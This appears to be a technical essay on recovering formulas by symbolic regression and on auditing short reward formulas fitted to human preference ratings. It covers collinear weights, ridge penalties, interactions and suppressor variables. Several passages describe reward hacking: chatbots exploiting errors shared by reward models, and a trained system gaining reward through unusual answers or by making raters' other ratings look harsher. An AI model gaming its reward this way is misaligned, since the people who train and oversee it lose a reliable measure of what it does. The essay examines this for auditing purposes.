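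A formula can fit the data very accurately without being the one that produced them. *MorphingNet* (2026) reports an $R^2$ above 0.999 on 97.0% of SRBench's 130 problems with known equations, using data without noise. The figure falls to 70.1% at the highest noise level tested. The noiseless fits have a median of 59 operations and 216 constants, before a further search for simpler structure. A formula with 216 constants can be an excellent approximation, but it isn't one of the equations from Feynman's lectures that the benchmark uses.

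A formula can fit the data almost perfectly without being the one that produced them. *MOSAIC-SR* (2026) compares a new program with PySR on two older sets of equations, counting a fit as successful if its normalised squared error is below one in a million. The two programs succeeded equally often by this measure. But the new program recovered 75.0% of the 12 equations in the Nguyen set, while PySR recovered 8.3%. On 14 equations from a textbook on differential equations, the new program recovered 64.3% and PySR 42.9%.

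In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write formulas from data and compared it with other programs. Alongside the average $R^2$, they report how often a formula's largest relative error on the test points stays within a set tolerance. This still measures accuracy, but more strictly, because one large error is enough for a formula to fail, however well it fits elsewhere. They tested on SRBench's Feynman problems and part of LLM-SRBench, a 2025 benchmark with new and altered equations that language models are less likely to have memorised.

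| Program | Feynman: average $R^2$ | Feynman: within tolerance | LLM-SRBench: average $R^2$ | LLM-SRBench: within tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2E | 0.911 | 41% | 0.725 | 16% |
| SNIP | 0.968 | 33% | 0.893 | 16% |
| PySR | 0.955 | 64% | 0.939 | 34% |
| SymbolicLM | 0.957 | 65% | 0.948 | 41% |

SNIP has the highest $R^2$ on the Feynman problems, but PySR finds twice as many formulas that stay within the tolerance. On the altered equations, even the best program fails the stricter test more than half the time.

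ERBench measures recovery on 1,000 formulas that Kahlmeyer and colleagues keep secret. PySR recovered 29% of them, and gplearn, an older genetic programming package, recovered 5%. Operon, DSR and E2E recovered essentially none. All the programs ran with their default settings, so tuning might improve these figures. In a separate analysis on the Feynman equations, PySR recovered nearly all those with one to three operators and almost none with more than 13. This is somewhat encouraging for people who want short objectives, but only if the rule that produced the data is also short.

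Noise lowers recovery further, though results differ on how much. Kahlmeyer and colleagues found that PySR's recovery rate declined steadily as they added noise, while *Beyond Error-Based Optimization* (2026) reports a sharp fall to nearly 0% for PySR and another genetic programming method. *EditSR* (2026) finds that recovery by several leading programs falls faster than their accuracy, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would underestimate how much noise reduces recovery.

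A reported "recovery rate" may measure how well a formula predicts rather than whether it matches the original equation. *Coefficient Calibration as Selection Pressure in Symbolic Regression* (2026) counts an equation as recovered if the formula's $R^2$ is above 0.99 on noiseless test data. It uses this test because algebra software often failed to recognise equivalent formulas, which is how Richardson's theorem shows up in practice. Kahlmeyer and colleagues had the same worry, but their symbolic check gave the same results as a numerical check at 1,000 points. *LegoSR* (2026) keeps a symbolic definition for ordinary equations but counts a problem as solved if any one of a program's three runs succeeds.

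### Ranking every short formula

A program can fail on a benchmark because its search never tried the true formula. On the benchmark where Desmond's method found the bell curve, PySR and three other programs missed it despite having 100,000 noiseless points, and Operon found it only in a longer form. *Exhaustive Symbolic Regression* introduced Desmond's method, which avoids this problem by generating every formula up to a given length from a chosen set of operators, fitting the constants of each and ranking them all by description length. The computation required grows exponentially with length, so Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira stopped at ten nodes and one input variable. If the true formula is in the list but does not come first, the failure has a cause other than the search.

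They applied the method to the expansion of the universe. The standard model of cosmology gives the expansion rate $H$ as

$$H^2 = \theta_0 + \theta_1(1+z)^3,$$

where $z$, the redshift, measures how much the expansion has stretched the light from a distant object, and so how long ago the light set out. Among 5.2 million candidates, this law ranked 39th on 32 measurements from ageing galaxies and 37th on 1,590 exploding stars. The best formula for the exploding stars was

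$$H^2 = \theta_0(1+z)^{1+z}.$$

No physical theory suggests raising a quantity to its own power. The standard law fitted the supernova data 4.3 nats better than the formula that does this, but its structure took 5.5 more nats to describe and its constants took 3.7 more. Overall, the standard law scored 4.9 nats worse, which corresponds to odds of 136 to 1 against it.

With the fitted constants, the two formulas give expansion rates of 97.9 and 99.1 kilometres per second per megaparsec at a redshift of 0.5. At a redshift of 3, they give 342 and 1,170. Most of the measurements lie below a redshift of 1, where the formulas give similar rates. Bartlett, Desmond and Ferreira conclude that these measurements are not enough to identify the standard law. They do not treat the ranking as evidence against that law, which has support from other data and from theory.

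Researchers simulated galaxy measurements that obey the standard law to find out what data a formula search would need to rank that law first. Reducing the errors helped more than adding measurements. With errors of 20%, about the current level, the search needed roughly 1,000 measurements. With errors of 10% it needed a few hundred, and with errors of 5% ten were enough.

Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, studied a pattern in how galaxies rotate. At each distance from a galaxy's centre, the actual acceleration of stars and gas is closely related to the acceleration that the visible matter's gravity would produce. Some physicists see this as evidence for MOND, a theory that changes the laws of motion or gravity at very low accelerations instead of adding dark matter. MOND predicts how the relation behaves at its two extremes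 but does not specify the formula in between. *MOND impact on and of the recently updated mass-discrepancy-acceleration relation* (2016) notes that many formulas consistent with the theory would fit the data equally well.

Desmond and colleagues ranked about 22 million formulas on 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies, and many beat the usual MOND formulas. They then generated artificial data from one of those MOND formulas, with the same range and errors as the real data. Fifteen other formulas beat the one that had produced the data. The winner was

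$$y = \sqrt{x} + 0.63x + 0.009,$$

where $x$ is the acceleration due to visible matter. It agrees with the true formula to three digits at $x = 0.1$ and $x = 1$. At $x = 1000$, far beyond the largest measured value of 65, it gives 662 where the true formula gives 1,000.

Most of the top formulas also shared the same error. At high accelerations, the true relation approaches a straight line with a slope of 1. Eight of the ten best formulas approach a straight line too, but seven of these have a slope of 0.63 or 0.64. The estimated uncertainty in the slope was about 0.003, and the slope varied by about 0.02 between simulated datasets. An auditor who checked the formula by refitting it to new data of the same kind would have found a stable but incorrect slope.

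Desmond and colleagues say that more measurements with the same range and errors would not make the true formula rank first. Several wrong formulas fitted the artificial data slightly better than the true one, and more of the same data would increase that advantage. Desmond and colleagues recommend measuring a wider range of accelerations instead. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues' theorem that enough data always reveals the true formula applies to a different setting, with exact inputs and errors only in the output. In the galaxy data, both accelerations have errors, and Desmond and colleagues report a small bias in their fitting method.

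When the data are weak, the measure of simplicity can decide the result. Desmond also ranked formulas for the energy field that may have driven the universe's earliest expansion, using only three numbers as data. The shortest description was $\exp(-\exp(\exp(\exp(\phi))))$, which he thinks is unlikely to come from a sensible theory. He then kept the same data but replaced the penalty on symbols with one that favours formulas resembling those in the physics literature. With one of his two operator sets, the top-ranked formula became $\theta_0(\theta_1 + (\ln\phi)^2)$.

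### Two formulas for the solar system

Predicting new observations is a harder test than fitting old ones, but a formula can pass it and still be wrong. In the eighteenth century, the German astronomers Johann Titius and Johann Bode popularised a rule for the distances of the planets from the Sun:

$$a = 0.4 + 0.3 \times 2^n,$$

where the Earth's distance is 1. Venus has $n = 0$, the Earth 1, Mars 2, Jupiter 4 and Saturn 5, while Mercury gets 0.4 alone. William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781 at a distance of 19.2, and the rule gives 19.6. The rule also left a gap at 2.8, and in 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi found Ceres, the largest asteroid, at 2.77. Then in 1846 astronomers found Neptune at 30.1, where the rule gives 38.8. Nobody had a physical reason for the rule, so its two successes gave little assurance about the next planet.

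The best example of a program recovering a true law also comes from the solar system. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network on 30 years of orbits of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) to predict each body's acceleration. One part of the network calculated something like a force between each pair of bodies, and they then used PySR to search for a formula that imitated this part. The highest-scoring of more than a hundred million candidates was Newton's law of gravity, with a force proportional to the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance.

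The formula then predicted three further years of orbits better than the network it came from. The network also estimated the masses of the bodies, with an average error of 9.1%. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and estimated the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. This is strong evidence for formulas where a simple law exists, and it shows that a surrogate formula can be more accurate than the network it imitates.

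However, the conditions were unusually good. NASA computes the orbits from its own gravitational model, fitted to observations, so the data were very clean. The distances between the bodies covered several orders of magnitude. Lemos and colleagues also built Newton's second and third laws into the network, so that force equalled mass times acceleration and every force had an equal and opposite partner. They trained it to treat all directions alike. They say they could recover the law of gravitation only because of such assumptions, and they suggest treating a program's formulas as a shortlist for further experiments.

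### From measurements to preferences

People who compare two replies make a choice rather than a measurement with a normally distributed error, and different people, or the same person on another day, may choose differently. Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues expect other kinds of noise to give qualitatively similar results, but their theorem covers only normal errors, so it applies to preference data by analogy.

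Description length still gives a rough idea of how much preference data a true formula would need. A formula that ignores the replies treats each choice as a coin flip, which takes $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nats to record. If raters pick the better reply 75% of the time, the true reward formula reduces this to 0.562 nats. If that formula has three constants and its structure takes 10 nats to describe, as in the earlier example, it gives a shorter total description than the coin flip after about 130 comparisons. If raters pick the better reply only 60% of the time, it needs about 1,000.

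Developers usually collect far more comparisons than that. The bigger difficulty, as in the astronomy examples, is that a wrong formula can nearly agree with the true one on all the available data. Physicists can often use established theory to exclude such formulas. There is much less theory about what makes a reply good, and raters' choices may not follow any short formula.

Neural reward models have the same problem, since noise and a narrow range of data limit every learning method. If the objective in use is a short formula, a reader at least knows exactly what the system is rewarded for, even if the raters had something else in mind. Watching the trained system won't necessarily reveal the raters' rule either, because different rewards can produce the same behaviour.

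An auditor can better distinguish the candidate formulas by asking for data where they disagree. Suppose individual ratings of written explanations scatter around the parabola from the earlier example by about 1 point. Between zero and four worked examples, the parabola and the sine differ by less than 0.1, so it would take about 4,000 ratings to favour the parabola by odds of roughly 150 to 1 (5 nats). At ten worked examples, the two formulas are more than 30 points apart, so a handful of ratings would be enough to tell which one fits.

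## How much a formula changes when the data change

Before collecting new ratings, an auditor can check how firmly the existing ones determine the formula, usually by repeating the search on a fresh or resampled dataset and comparing the results. The search may return the same terms with different weights, or different terms. An unstable formula gives the auditor little basis for saying what the raters want, but a stable one can still be wrong, like the slope in the galaxy data.

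### Weights that the data barely determine

Take a formula that scores answers with a weighted sum of features, such as ratings for accuracy and completeness. Rescale the score and every feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With one feature and $N$ data points, the fitted weight has a variance of $\sigma^2/N$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance that the formula leaves unexplained. With several features, least squares can estimate a feature's weight only from the part of that feature that the others don't predict. Let $R_f^2$ be the share of feature $f$'s variance that a linear regression on the other features accounts for. The rest has a variance of $1 - R_f^2$, so

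$$\mathrm{Var}(w_f) = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1-R_f^2}.$$

The last factor, the variance inflation factor, becomes large when the features are strongly correlated (multicollinearity). With two features, $R_f^2$ is the square of their correlation. If the correlation is 0.99, the factor is $1/(1-0.9801)$, or about 50. The standard error is then about 7 times what it would be without the correlation, and an analyst would need about 50 times as much data to bring it back down.

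The sum of the two weights is much easier to estimate than their difference. The variance of the sum is $2/(1+r)$ times $\sigma^2/N$, where $r$ is the correlation, while the variance of the difference is $2/(1-r)$ times $\sigma^2/N$. At $r = 0.99$ these multipliers are 1.005 and 200, so the standard error of the difference is 14 times that of the sum. The data can therefore give clear evidence that raters like answers that are accurate and complete, but little evidence of how much each quality matters.

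Suppose accuracy has a correlation of 0.60 with the raters' score and completeness one of 0.58. Least squares gives accuracy a weight of 1.30 and completeness a weight of −0.70. If the two correlations trade places, a change of only 0.02 in each, the weights trade places too, and the formula now penalises accuracy. With 30 ratings, the standard error of the gap between the weights is about 2, as large as the gap itself. A reader who saw only the −0.70 might conclude that raters dislike complete answers. (Negative weights like this can also be reproducible, as with what statisticians call suppressor variables.)

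Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression*, looked for these effects in two physics datasets. One has 21,263 superconducting materials, and the task is to predict the temperature below which each loses its electrical resistance. Its 81 features are the number of elements in the material and ten statistics, such as the mean and the range, for each of eight properties of those elements. The other dataset has 40,000 particles from simulations of a glass-forming liquid, and the task is to predict how far each particle will move. Its 60 features are six local properties, each averaged over ten distances.

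In the first test, a linear formula was fitted to each of 500 resamples with ten data points per feature. In both datasets, the weights varied so much between resamples that their error bars were often at least as large as their means. One of the largest weights in the superconductor formula was on the weighted mean of the atomic radius, which the other features predict almost perfectly. Its variance inflation factor was about 10,000, and statisticians commonly treat 10 as severe.

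They then used 200 data points per feature. The error bars shrank, as the equation implies, and the weights became reproducible. The formulas also predicted new data well, with a test $R^2$ of 0.735 for the superconductors and 0.739 for the particles. But the weights were still hard to interpret, because many similar features had weights with opposite signs. For example, the mean and the geometric mean of the atomic masses are closely related and correlate in the same direction with the critical temperature, yet one had a positive weight and the other a negative one.

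Such a pair of weights may still carry information. The gap between the mean and the geometric mean grows as the masses differ more. Opposite weights could therefore be an indirect way of scoring a mixture of light and heavy atoms, and a reader would miss this by interpreting each weight separately.

The standard remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The analyst chooses its strength, $\alpha$. Sharma and colleagues proved that, for a common generalisation of the variance inflation factor to ridge regression, no feature's factor can exceed $1/(4\alpha)$, however correlated the features are. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.025 therefore keeps every factor at 10 or less. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the error bars shrank greatly even with ten data points per feature, most of the alternating signs disappeared, and the formulas still predicted well.

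However, the weights now depend on $\alpha$. The table shows what ridge regression does to the example of accuracy and completeness.

| Penalty strength $\alpha$ | Weight on accuracy | Weight on completeness | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | −0.70 | 0.370 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | −0.21 | 0.365 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.353 |

The fit hardly changes, but the formula goes from penalizing completeness to rewarding it. Sharma and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data and concluded that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one value of $\alpha$ for interpreting the weights. They recommend selecting fewer features instead.

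The choice of formula makes little difference for ordinary answers, because their accuracy and completeness rise and fall together. But an answer one standard deviation above average in accuracy and one below in completeness scores 2.00 under the formula in the top row and 0.18 under the one in the bottom row. The gap between its accuracy and completeness ratings is 14 times the typical gap in the data, so the raters have almost certainly never seen answers like this. A system trained to maximise the top formula would be rewarded for writing them.

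### When the terms themselves change

The sine formula fitted the five ratings of written explanations better than the parabola did, but a small change in one rating would have reversed this. If the rating for two worked examples had been 2.0 instead of 2.1, the parabola would have had the smaller squared error, 0.022 against 0.024.

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman used the name "Rashomon effect" for cases where very different models fit the same data about equally well, after the Akira Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model in a chosen class whose error is within a small margin of the best. Rudin is optimistic about large Rashomon sets because they are likely to include a readable model. But they may include several readable models that appear to show different things, which is a drawback for an auditor.

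Chang, Tan and colleagues found this in generalised additive models in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020). These models add up one curve per feature, so a reader can plot each feature's effect separately. One of the study's datasets covers 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, with six features and a record of who reoffended. Courts there used COMPAS, the risk tool that ProPublica investigated.

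Two of the models were sums of small decision trees and differed mainly in how they chose features. The dense version went through all the features in turn, while the sparse version always took whichever feature reduced the error most. Given one defendant who reoffended and one who did not, the dense version ranked them correctly 74.3% of the time and the sparse version 74.5%. But the dense version showed a clear effect for race, and the sparse version showed almost none. Chang and colleagues explain that a sparse method can move the effect of race onto other features that correlate with it. An auditor who read only the sparse model could therefore miss racial bias in the data.

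The sparse version also did worse for some small groups. Its prediction loss was 0.5% higher than the dense version's overall, but 6.5% higher for Asian defendants. This is weak evidence on its own, because there were only 31 Asian defendants and the sparse version did better for the 11 Native American defendants. The tendency was clearer in a larger dataset on incomes, where the sparse version's loss was 5% higher overall and 19% higher for the smallest racial category, which had 271 people.

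In intensive care records, the choice of method affected whether a fault in the data was visible. Hospitals often don't measure how well healthier patients absorb oxygen, and whoever prepared the records had filled the gaps with the average value, 332. Two of the additive models showed a sudden drop in the risk of death at exactly 332. A third used smooth curves, which can't represent a sudden drop, so it didn't show the fault and distorted the estimated risk for patients with nearby values.

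Chang and colleagues also generated artificial outcomes from known additive models to see which methods recovered the true curves. Each method did best on outcomes from a model of its own type. Some tree-based methods put a jump in risk at a blood pressure of 225 even when the true curve was smooth. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes several ways data can fail to determine such curves and argues for restraint in calling these models suitable for safety-critical use.

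### Counting how often a term appears

If small changes in the data can alter a formula's terms, an analyst can refit the formula to many altered datasets and count how often each term appears. Fasel, Kutz and colleagues (2021) did this in *Ensemble-SINDy* for SINDy, the method that deletes terms with small weights from a library of candidates. One version runs SINDy on 100 datasets, each made by drawing points at random with replacement from the original data until the new dataset is the same size. Each new dataset leaves out about 37% of the original points and repeats others. A term's inclusion probability is the share of the 100 formulas that contain it. In their tests, they averaged the weights and dropped every term with an inclusion probability below 0.6.

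Another version resamples the library instead, so each run can use only some of the candidate terms. Fasel and colleagues tested it on five known physics equations, with many sets of random noise for each. The table shows how often each method selected exactly the right terms.

| Equation | Noise level | One fit | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviscid Burgers | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
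| Nonlinear Schrödinger | 50% | 82% | 100% |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 100% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| Reaction–diffusion | 20% | 0% | 99.5% |

For the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, the single fit selected the wrong set of terms for one noisy dataset in eight. For the reaction–diffusion equation, it was wrong every time and gave a linear oscillator instead. The ensemble nearly always selected the right terms for both. It also found the terms of the standard predator–prey equations from a small real dataset, 21 yearly counts of lynx and hare pelts from the Hudson Bay Company.

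*Convergence of uncertainty estimates in Ensemble and Bayesian sparse model discovery* (2023) gives theoretical support for these results. It proves that selecting terms by inclusion probability finds the correct formula once the sample is large enough, and that the chance of error falls exponentially as the sample grows.

Strong correlations between features can make inclusion probabilities misleading in smaller samples. Suppose 50 of the 100 formulas include accuracy and the other 50 include completeness, because the two features are interchangeable. Each has an inclusion probability of 0.5, so a threshold of 0.6 removes both, even though every formula contains one of them. An auditor should therefore also count how often at least one feature from a correlated group appears.

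The ensemble can also show where more data would help. *How Low Can You Go?* (2026) calculates the spread of the formulas' predictions at any input. In one test, Fasel and colleagues repeatedly collected new data from the starting point where the forecasts varied most, and the weights stabilized with less data than random sampling needed. For a reward, the equivalent would be collecting new ratings of the replies whose scores vary most across the ensemble.

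Resampling requires one fit per dataset. With SINDy, 100 fits take seconds. An open-ended search over expressions can take many minutes, and 100 searches may return 100 different formulas that share few terms that can be counted.

### One form for several datasets

Another remedy is to look for a formula whose structure works for several datasets while its constants differ between them. Russeil, Olivetti de França and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-View Symbolic Regression*, give the example of an epidemic in several countries. The same equation might describe every outbreak, with a different rate of spread in each. Their program judges a candidate form $f$ by fitting its constants $\theta_i$ separately to each dataset $i$ and keeping the worst result:

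$$\min_f\ \max_i\ \min_{\theta_i}\ L\big(f(x_i;\theta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

Here $L$ is the error. A form that fits every dataset but one therefore gets a poor score.

One test used four datasets of 20 points from the same cubic curve, each covering a quarter of its range. When the data were noisy, searches on a single dataset often returned a simpler polynomial, because a short piece of a cubic looks much like a parabola. A combined search on all four datasets recovered a correct formula at almost every combination of noise level and maximum formula length.

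Real data gave less agreement. Russeil, Olivetti de França and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-view Symbolic Regression methods in physical sciences*, ran four programs on five real collections of datasets, including the rotation curves of 26 galaxies, which give the speed of matter at each distance $X$ from the centre. PySR's best formula for the galaxies was

$$A + \sqrt{X^{KX} + B},$$

where $A$ and $B$ differ between galaxies and $K$ is the same for all. Operon's best was

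$$A\big((B + Ce^{DX})^4\big)^E,$$

with five constants for each galaxy. The programs all fitted the galaxies well, using formulas with different structures. Sharing a form across datasets rules out many candidates, but here the result still depended on the program.

The method has other drawbacks. PySR took about half an hour per run on the galaxies and reached the time limit. For a set of exploding stars, it found a formula with only two constants per star but seven more shared by all the stars. Russeil and colleagues think experts would probably reject this formula as too hard to interpret. Every real dataset they tried had a single input variable, while a reward formula would usually have several.

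In a reward audit, each dataset could be the ratings from one group of people. If the same form fitted every group but with different weights, that would show that the groups value the same qualities to different degrees. If no short form fitted every group, a single formula would misrepresent some of them. But splitting the ratings leaves less data to estimate each group's weights, which matters most when the features overlap.

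### Formulas fitted to people's ratings

Ratings of different attributes of chatbot replies overlap a great deal. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of the same name, with 21,362 replies rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. It reports each attribute's correlation with helpfulness for this dataset and the earlier HelpSteer. The last column shows the variance inflation that the HelpSteer2 correlation alone would cause.

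| Attribute | Correlation in HelpSteer | Correlation in HelpSteer2 | Variance inflation in HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 9.0 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 1.03 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.00 |

In a formula that includes both helpfulness and correctness, the standard errors of their weights are at least 3 times what they would be if the two attributes were uncorrelated. Correlations among the other attributes can only raise these errors. The figure is approximate for preference data, because a formula fitted to choices between two replies uses the differences in their ratings, which may be correlated differently.

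An inflation factor of 9 raises a weight's standard error as much as discarding eight ninths of the data would. That would be a severe problem with 90 comparisons, but 9,000 would still give the precision of 1,000, and developers often have more than 9,000.

Some statements about what raters want are more reliable than others when the data change. "Raters prefer replies that are helpful and correct" depends on the sum of the two weights, which is easy to estimate despite the correlation. "Raters care more about correctness than helpfulness" depends on the difference, whose standard error is nearly 6 times that of the sum. The overlap with helpfulness should have little effect on "Raters dislike long-winded replies", but verbosity may also overlap with complexity, which the table doesn't cover. These problems don't affect statements about what a formula in use rewards.

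More ratings can make the estimated difference between two weights more precise, but only for replies of the same kind as those rated. Correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 in HelpSteer, which corresponds to a variance inflation factor of 3.7. Wang and colleagues think the correlation later rose because stronger models wrote the newer replies. Nearly all of those were coherent, so factual accuracy did more to separate good replies from bad. Refitting a formula to replies from a newer model may therefore change its weights more than resampling the old data would.

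The HelpSteer2 researchers used a formula of this kind as a training reward:

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

A neural network with 70 billion parameters predicted the three ratings. The researchers searched for the weights that best separated good replies from bad ones on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. A similar search for a network with 340 billion parameters gave helpfulness a weight of 0.3 and correctness 0.74. Correctness counts for 1.2 times as much as helpfulness with the smaller network and 2.5 times as much with the larger one, while the weight on coherence is almost the same (0.45 and 0.46). One would expect this if helpfulness and correctness can largely replace each other. But the comparison doesn't measure instability, because the networks differ and the researchers tuned the weights to a benchmark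 instead of fitting them to preferences.

A later experiment shows that very different sets of terms can perform almost equally well. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one reward model to predict all five ratings and another to predict helpfulness alone. The first scored 92.4% on RewardBench and the second 93.0%. A developer could justify either, and the choice determines whether an auditor sees a separate term for verbosity.

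### Retraining a neural reward model

The individual weights of a neural reward model have no agreed meaning, so an auditor has to compare two training runs by their scores. In the same experiments, the researchers trained two reward models from the same starting network on the same preferences, with slightly different loss functions and learning rates. Both were right on 91.5% of RewardBench overall, so an auditor could not have told them apart by that figure alone. But the first scored 90.5% on the safety questions and 97.9% on reasoning, while the second scored 94.6% on safety and 94.8% on reasoning.

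Changing only the random seed can also matter. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary test data could give very different rewards when used to train a chatbot, because training produced replies unlike those in the data. Improving a chatbot's score under one reward model did not necessarily improve it under another trained on the same preferences. Averaging several reward models helped, especially when they differed in the seed for pretraining as well as for fine-tuning, but chatbots still exploited errors that the models shared.

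Neural reward models therefore have the same basic problem as the formulas for accuracy and completeness, which agree on ordinary answers and diverge on unusual ones. These results don't establish which kind of objective is more stable, since none of the experiments refitted both to the same resampled preferences. But finding the problem takes less computing power with a short formula. An auditor with the ratings can refit a weighted sum hundreds of times on a laptop and see which weights change, whereas retraining a network with 70 billion parameters takes a cluster of specialised processors each time. That advantage shrinks if a network supplies the ratings, as in the HelpSteer2 reward, because refitting the sum doesn't test whether retraining the network would change a reply's helpfulness rating.

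## How interactions between terms make a short formula hard to read

Refitting shows how precisely the data determine a formula's weights. But a reader can misread even exact weights when the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, which statisticians call an interaction.

Suppose a reward for written explanations uses two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $a$ be how much the explanation relies on worked examples and $b$ how much it relies on diagrams, and let

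$$r = 2a + 3b - 4ab.$$

Suppose a formula scores an explanation as $2a + 3b - 4ab$, where $a$ and $b$ measure its use of worked examples and diagrams on a scale from 0 to 1. An explanation with neither scores 0, one full of worked examples alone scores 2, and one full of diagrams alone scores 3, but one full of both scores only 1. The $2a$ term alone doesn't show how worked examples affect the score, because the effect of raising $a$ is $2 - 4b$. More worked examples therefore raise the score when $b$ is below 0.5 and lower it when $b$ is above 0.5. The effect of raising $b$ is $3 - 4a$, which changes from positive to negative at $a = 0.75$.

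These sign changes affect what a system learns from the reward. Suppose it starts with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$ and improves its score by small steps. Its score rises when it increases $a$ and falls when it increases $b$, so it moves to using only worked examples and stops at a score of 2. It never finds the better option of using only diagrams, although both weights in the formula are positive and the one on diagrams is larger.

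### Moving the zero point

Now measure both features from the middle of the scale, so that $a' = a - 0.5$ and $b' = b - 0.5$. Substituting these into the formula gives

$$r = 1.5 + b' - 4a'b'.$$

This formula gives every explanation the same score as before, but $a'$ no longer has its own weight, and the weight on diagrams has dropped from 3 to 1. Only the weight on the product is unchanged.

The 2 in the original formula is the effect of worked examples when there are no diagrams. In the new version, worked examples have no weight of their own because their effect is zero when diagrams are at 0.5. Both versions are correct, so a feature's coefficient has no fixed meaning when the feature also appears in a product. To interpret it, the reader must know where the builder set the other feature's zero point.

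### Separating main effects from interactions

Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, propose a rule for choosing among these versions. The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) splits any function into a constant, a main effect for each feature and an interaction for each group of features:

$$F(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots$$

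An interaction may contain only what the smaller terms can't represent. For a pair of features, this means the interaction must average to zero over each feature when the other is held fixed. The averages depend on how common each combination of inputs is. Given those frequencies, there is only one way to split the function into these terms, as long as no feature is completely determined by the others.

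Lengerich and colleagues' purification algorithm moves these averages out of the interactions and into the main effects. In a set of explanations where each feature is 0 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common, the term $-4ab$ averages −2 when $a = 1$, because it is 0 without diagrams and −4 with them. The algorithm moves this −2 into the main effect of $a$, which falls from 2 to 0. It then does the same for $b$, whose main effect falls from 3 to 1. The remaining interaction is +1 for explanations with exactly one of the two features and −1 for those with both or neither. After the algorithm moves the average of the main effects into the constant, the result matches the formula measured from 0.5.

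The results depend on how often each feature occurs. In the table, the two features are independent, and the main effect is the average change in score from adding the feature.

| Explanations with worked examples | Explanations with diagrams | Main effect of worked examples | Main effect of diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | +1 |
| 50% | 20% | +1.2 | +1 |
| 50% | 80% | −1.2 | +1 |
| 90% | 50% | 0 | −0.6 |

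Lengerich and colleagues say that the true distribution of the data is the right one to use but is seldom known. Training on a reward also changes the distribution. If a chatbot starts by using diagrams in 20% of its explanations and learns to use them in 80%, the main effect of worked examples goes from +1.2 to −1.2, even though the formula stays the same. An auditor should therefore repeat the analysis on the trained system's own outputs.

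A feature can be important even if its main effect is zero. In the first row of the table, adding worked examples always changes the score by 2 points, up or down depending on the diagrams. The interaction accounts for 80% of the variance in scores.

The same problem arises in models fitted to real data. Lengerich and colleagues plotted the interaction between latitude and longitude in a model of California house prices. Before purification, the most expensive property appeared to be in the Pacific Ocean. They also trained models to imitate COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Many main effects read directly from one tree-based model had the opposite sign to those from other models. After purification, a tree-based model with interactions largely agreed with the others, although the strength of the effects still depended on the assumed distribution.

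### A negative weight on an unrelated feature

A weight can mislead even in a formula without products. Suppose $z$ is the quality of a reply and $d$ is the leniency of the person rating it, and the two are independent. The rating is $x_1 = z + d$. A second feature, $x_2 = d$, measures leniency from the same person's ratings of other replies. The formula

$$z = x_1 - x_2$$

recovers the quality exactly. It gives leniency a weight of −1, but leniency has no correlation with quality. Features like $x_2$ are suppressor variables: they improve a prediction by removing noise from another feature. Someone who took the sign as a finding would conclude that lenient people rate worse replies. More data would not correct this, because the weight is already exact.

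In 2014 Stefan Haufe and colleagues warned brain-imaging researchers about this mistake. One sensor may pick up a brain signal plus noise, and another only the noise. A formula that extracts the signal needs a large negative weight on the second sensor, which a researcher could mistake for evidence of brain activity there. For linear formulas, their remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features, which gives each feature's covariance with the formula's output. If $z$ and $d$ both have a variance of 1,

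$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the rating varies with quality and leniency does not.

Software that explains a model's predictions often doesn't solve the problem. In 2023 Rick Wilming, Haufe and colleagues analyzed a simple two-feature classifier mathematically and found that most of the popular explanation methods they studied assign importance to the suppressor, a feature that is unrelated to the target on its own but helps the model remove noise from the other feature.

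The −1 coefficient on $x_2$ correctly tells an auditor what the formula rewards, but it is misleading as evidence about which replies are good. A system trained on $x_1 - x_2$ gains a point whenever it lowers the leniency measure by 1 without changing the rating, even if the reply is no better. It could do this by making the same person's other ratings look harsher.

### Interactions without a product

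Features can interact without being multiplied together, so a reader who looks only for products will miss some interactions. In $\tanh(a + b)$ the features are added, but tanh levels off, so the effect of raising $a$ depends on $b$. The slope with respect to $a$ is 1 when both features are 0 and about 0.07 when both are 1. With deeper nesting, the effect of an inner feature is multiplied by the slope of every function around it, and each slope can depend on other features.

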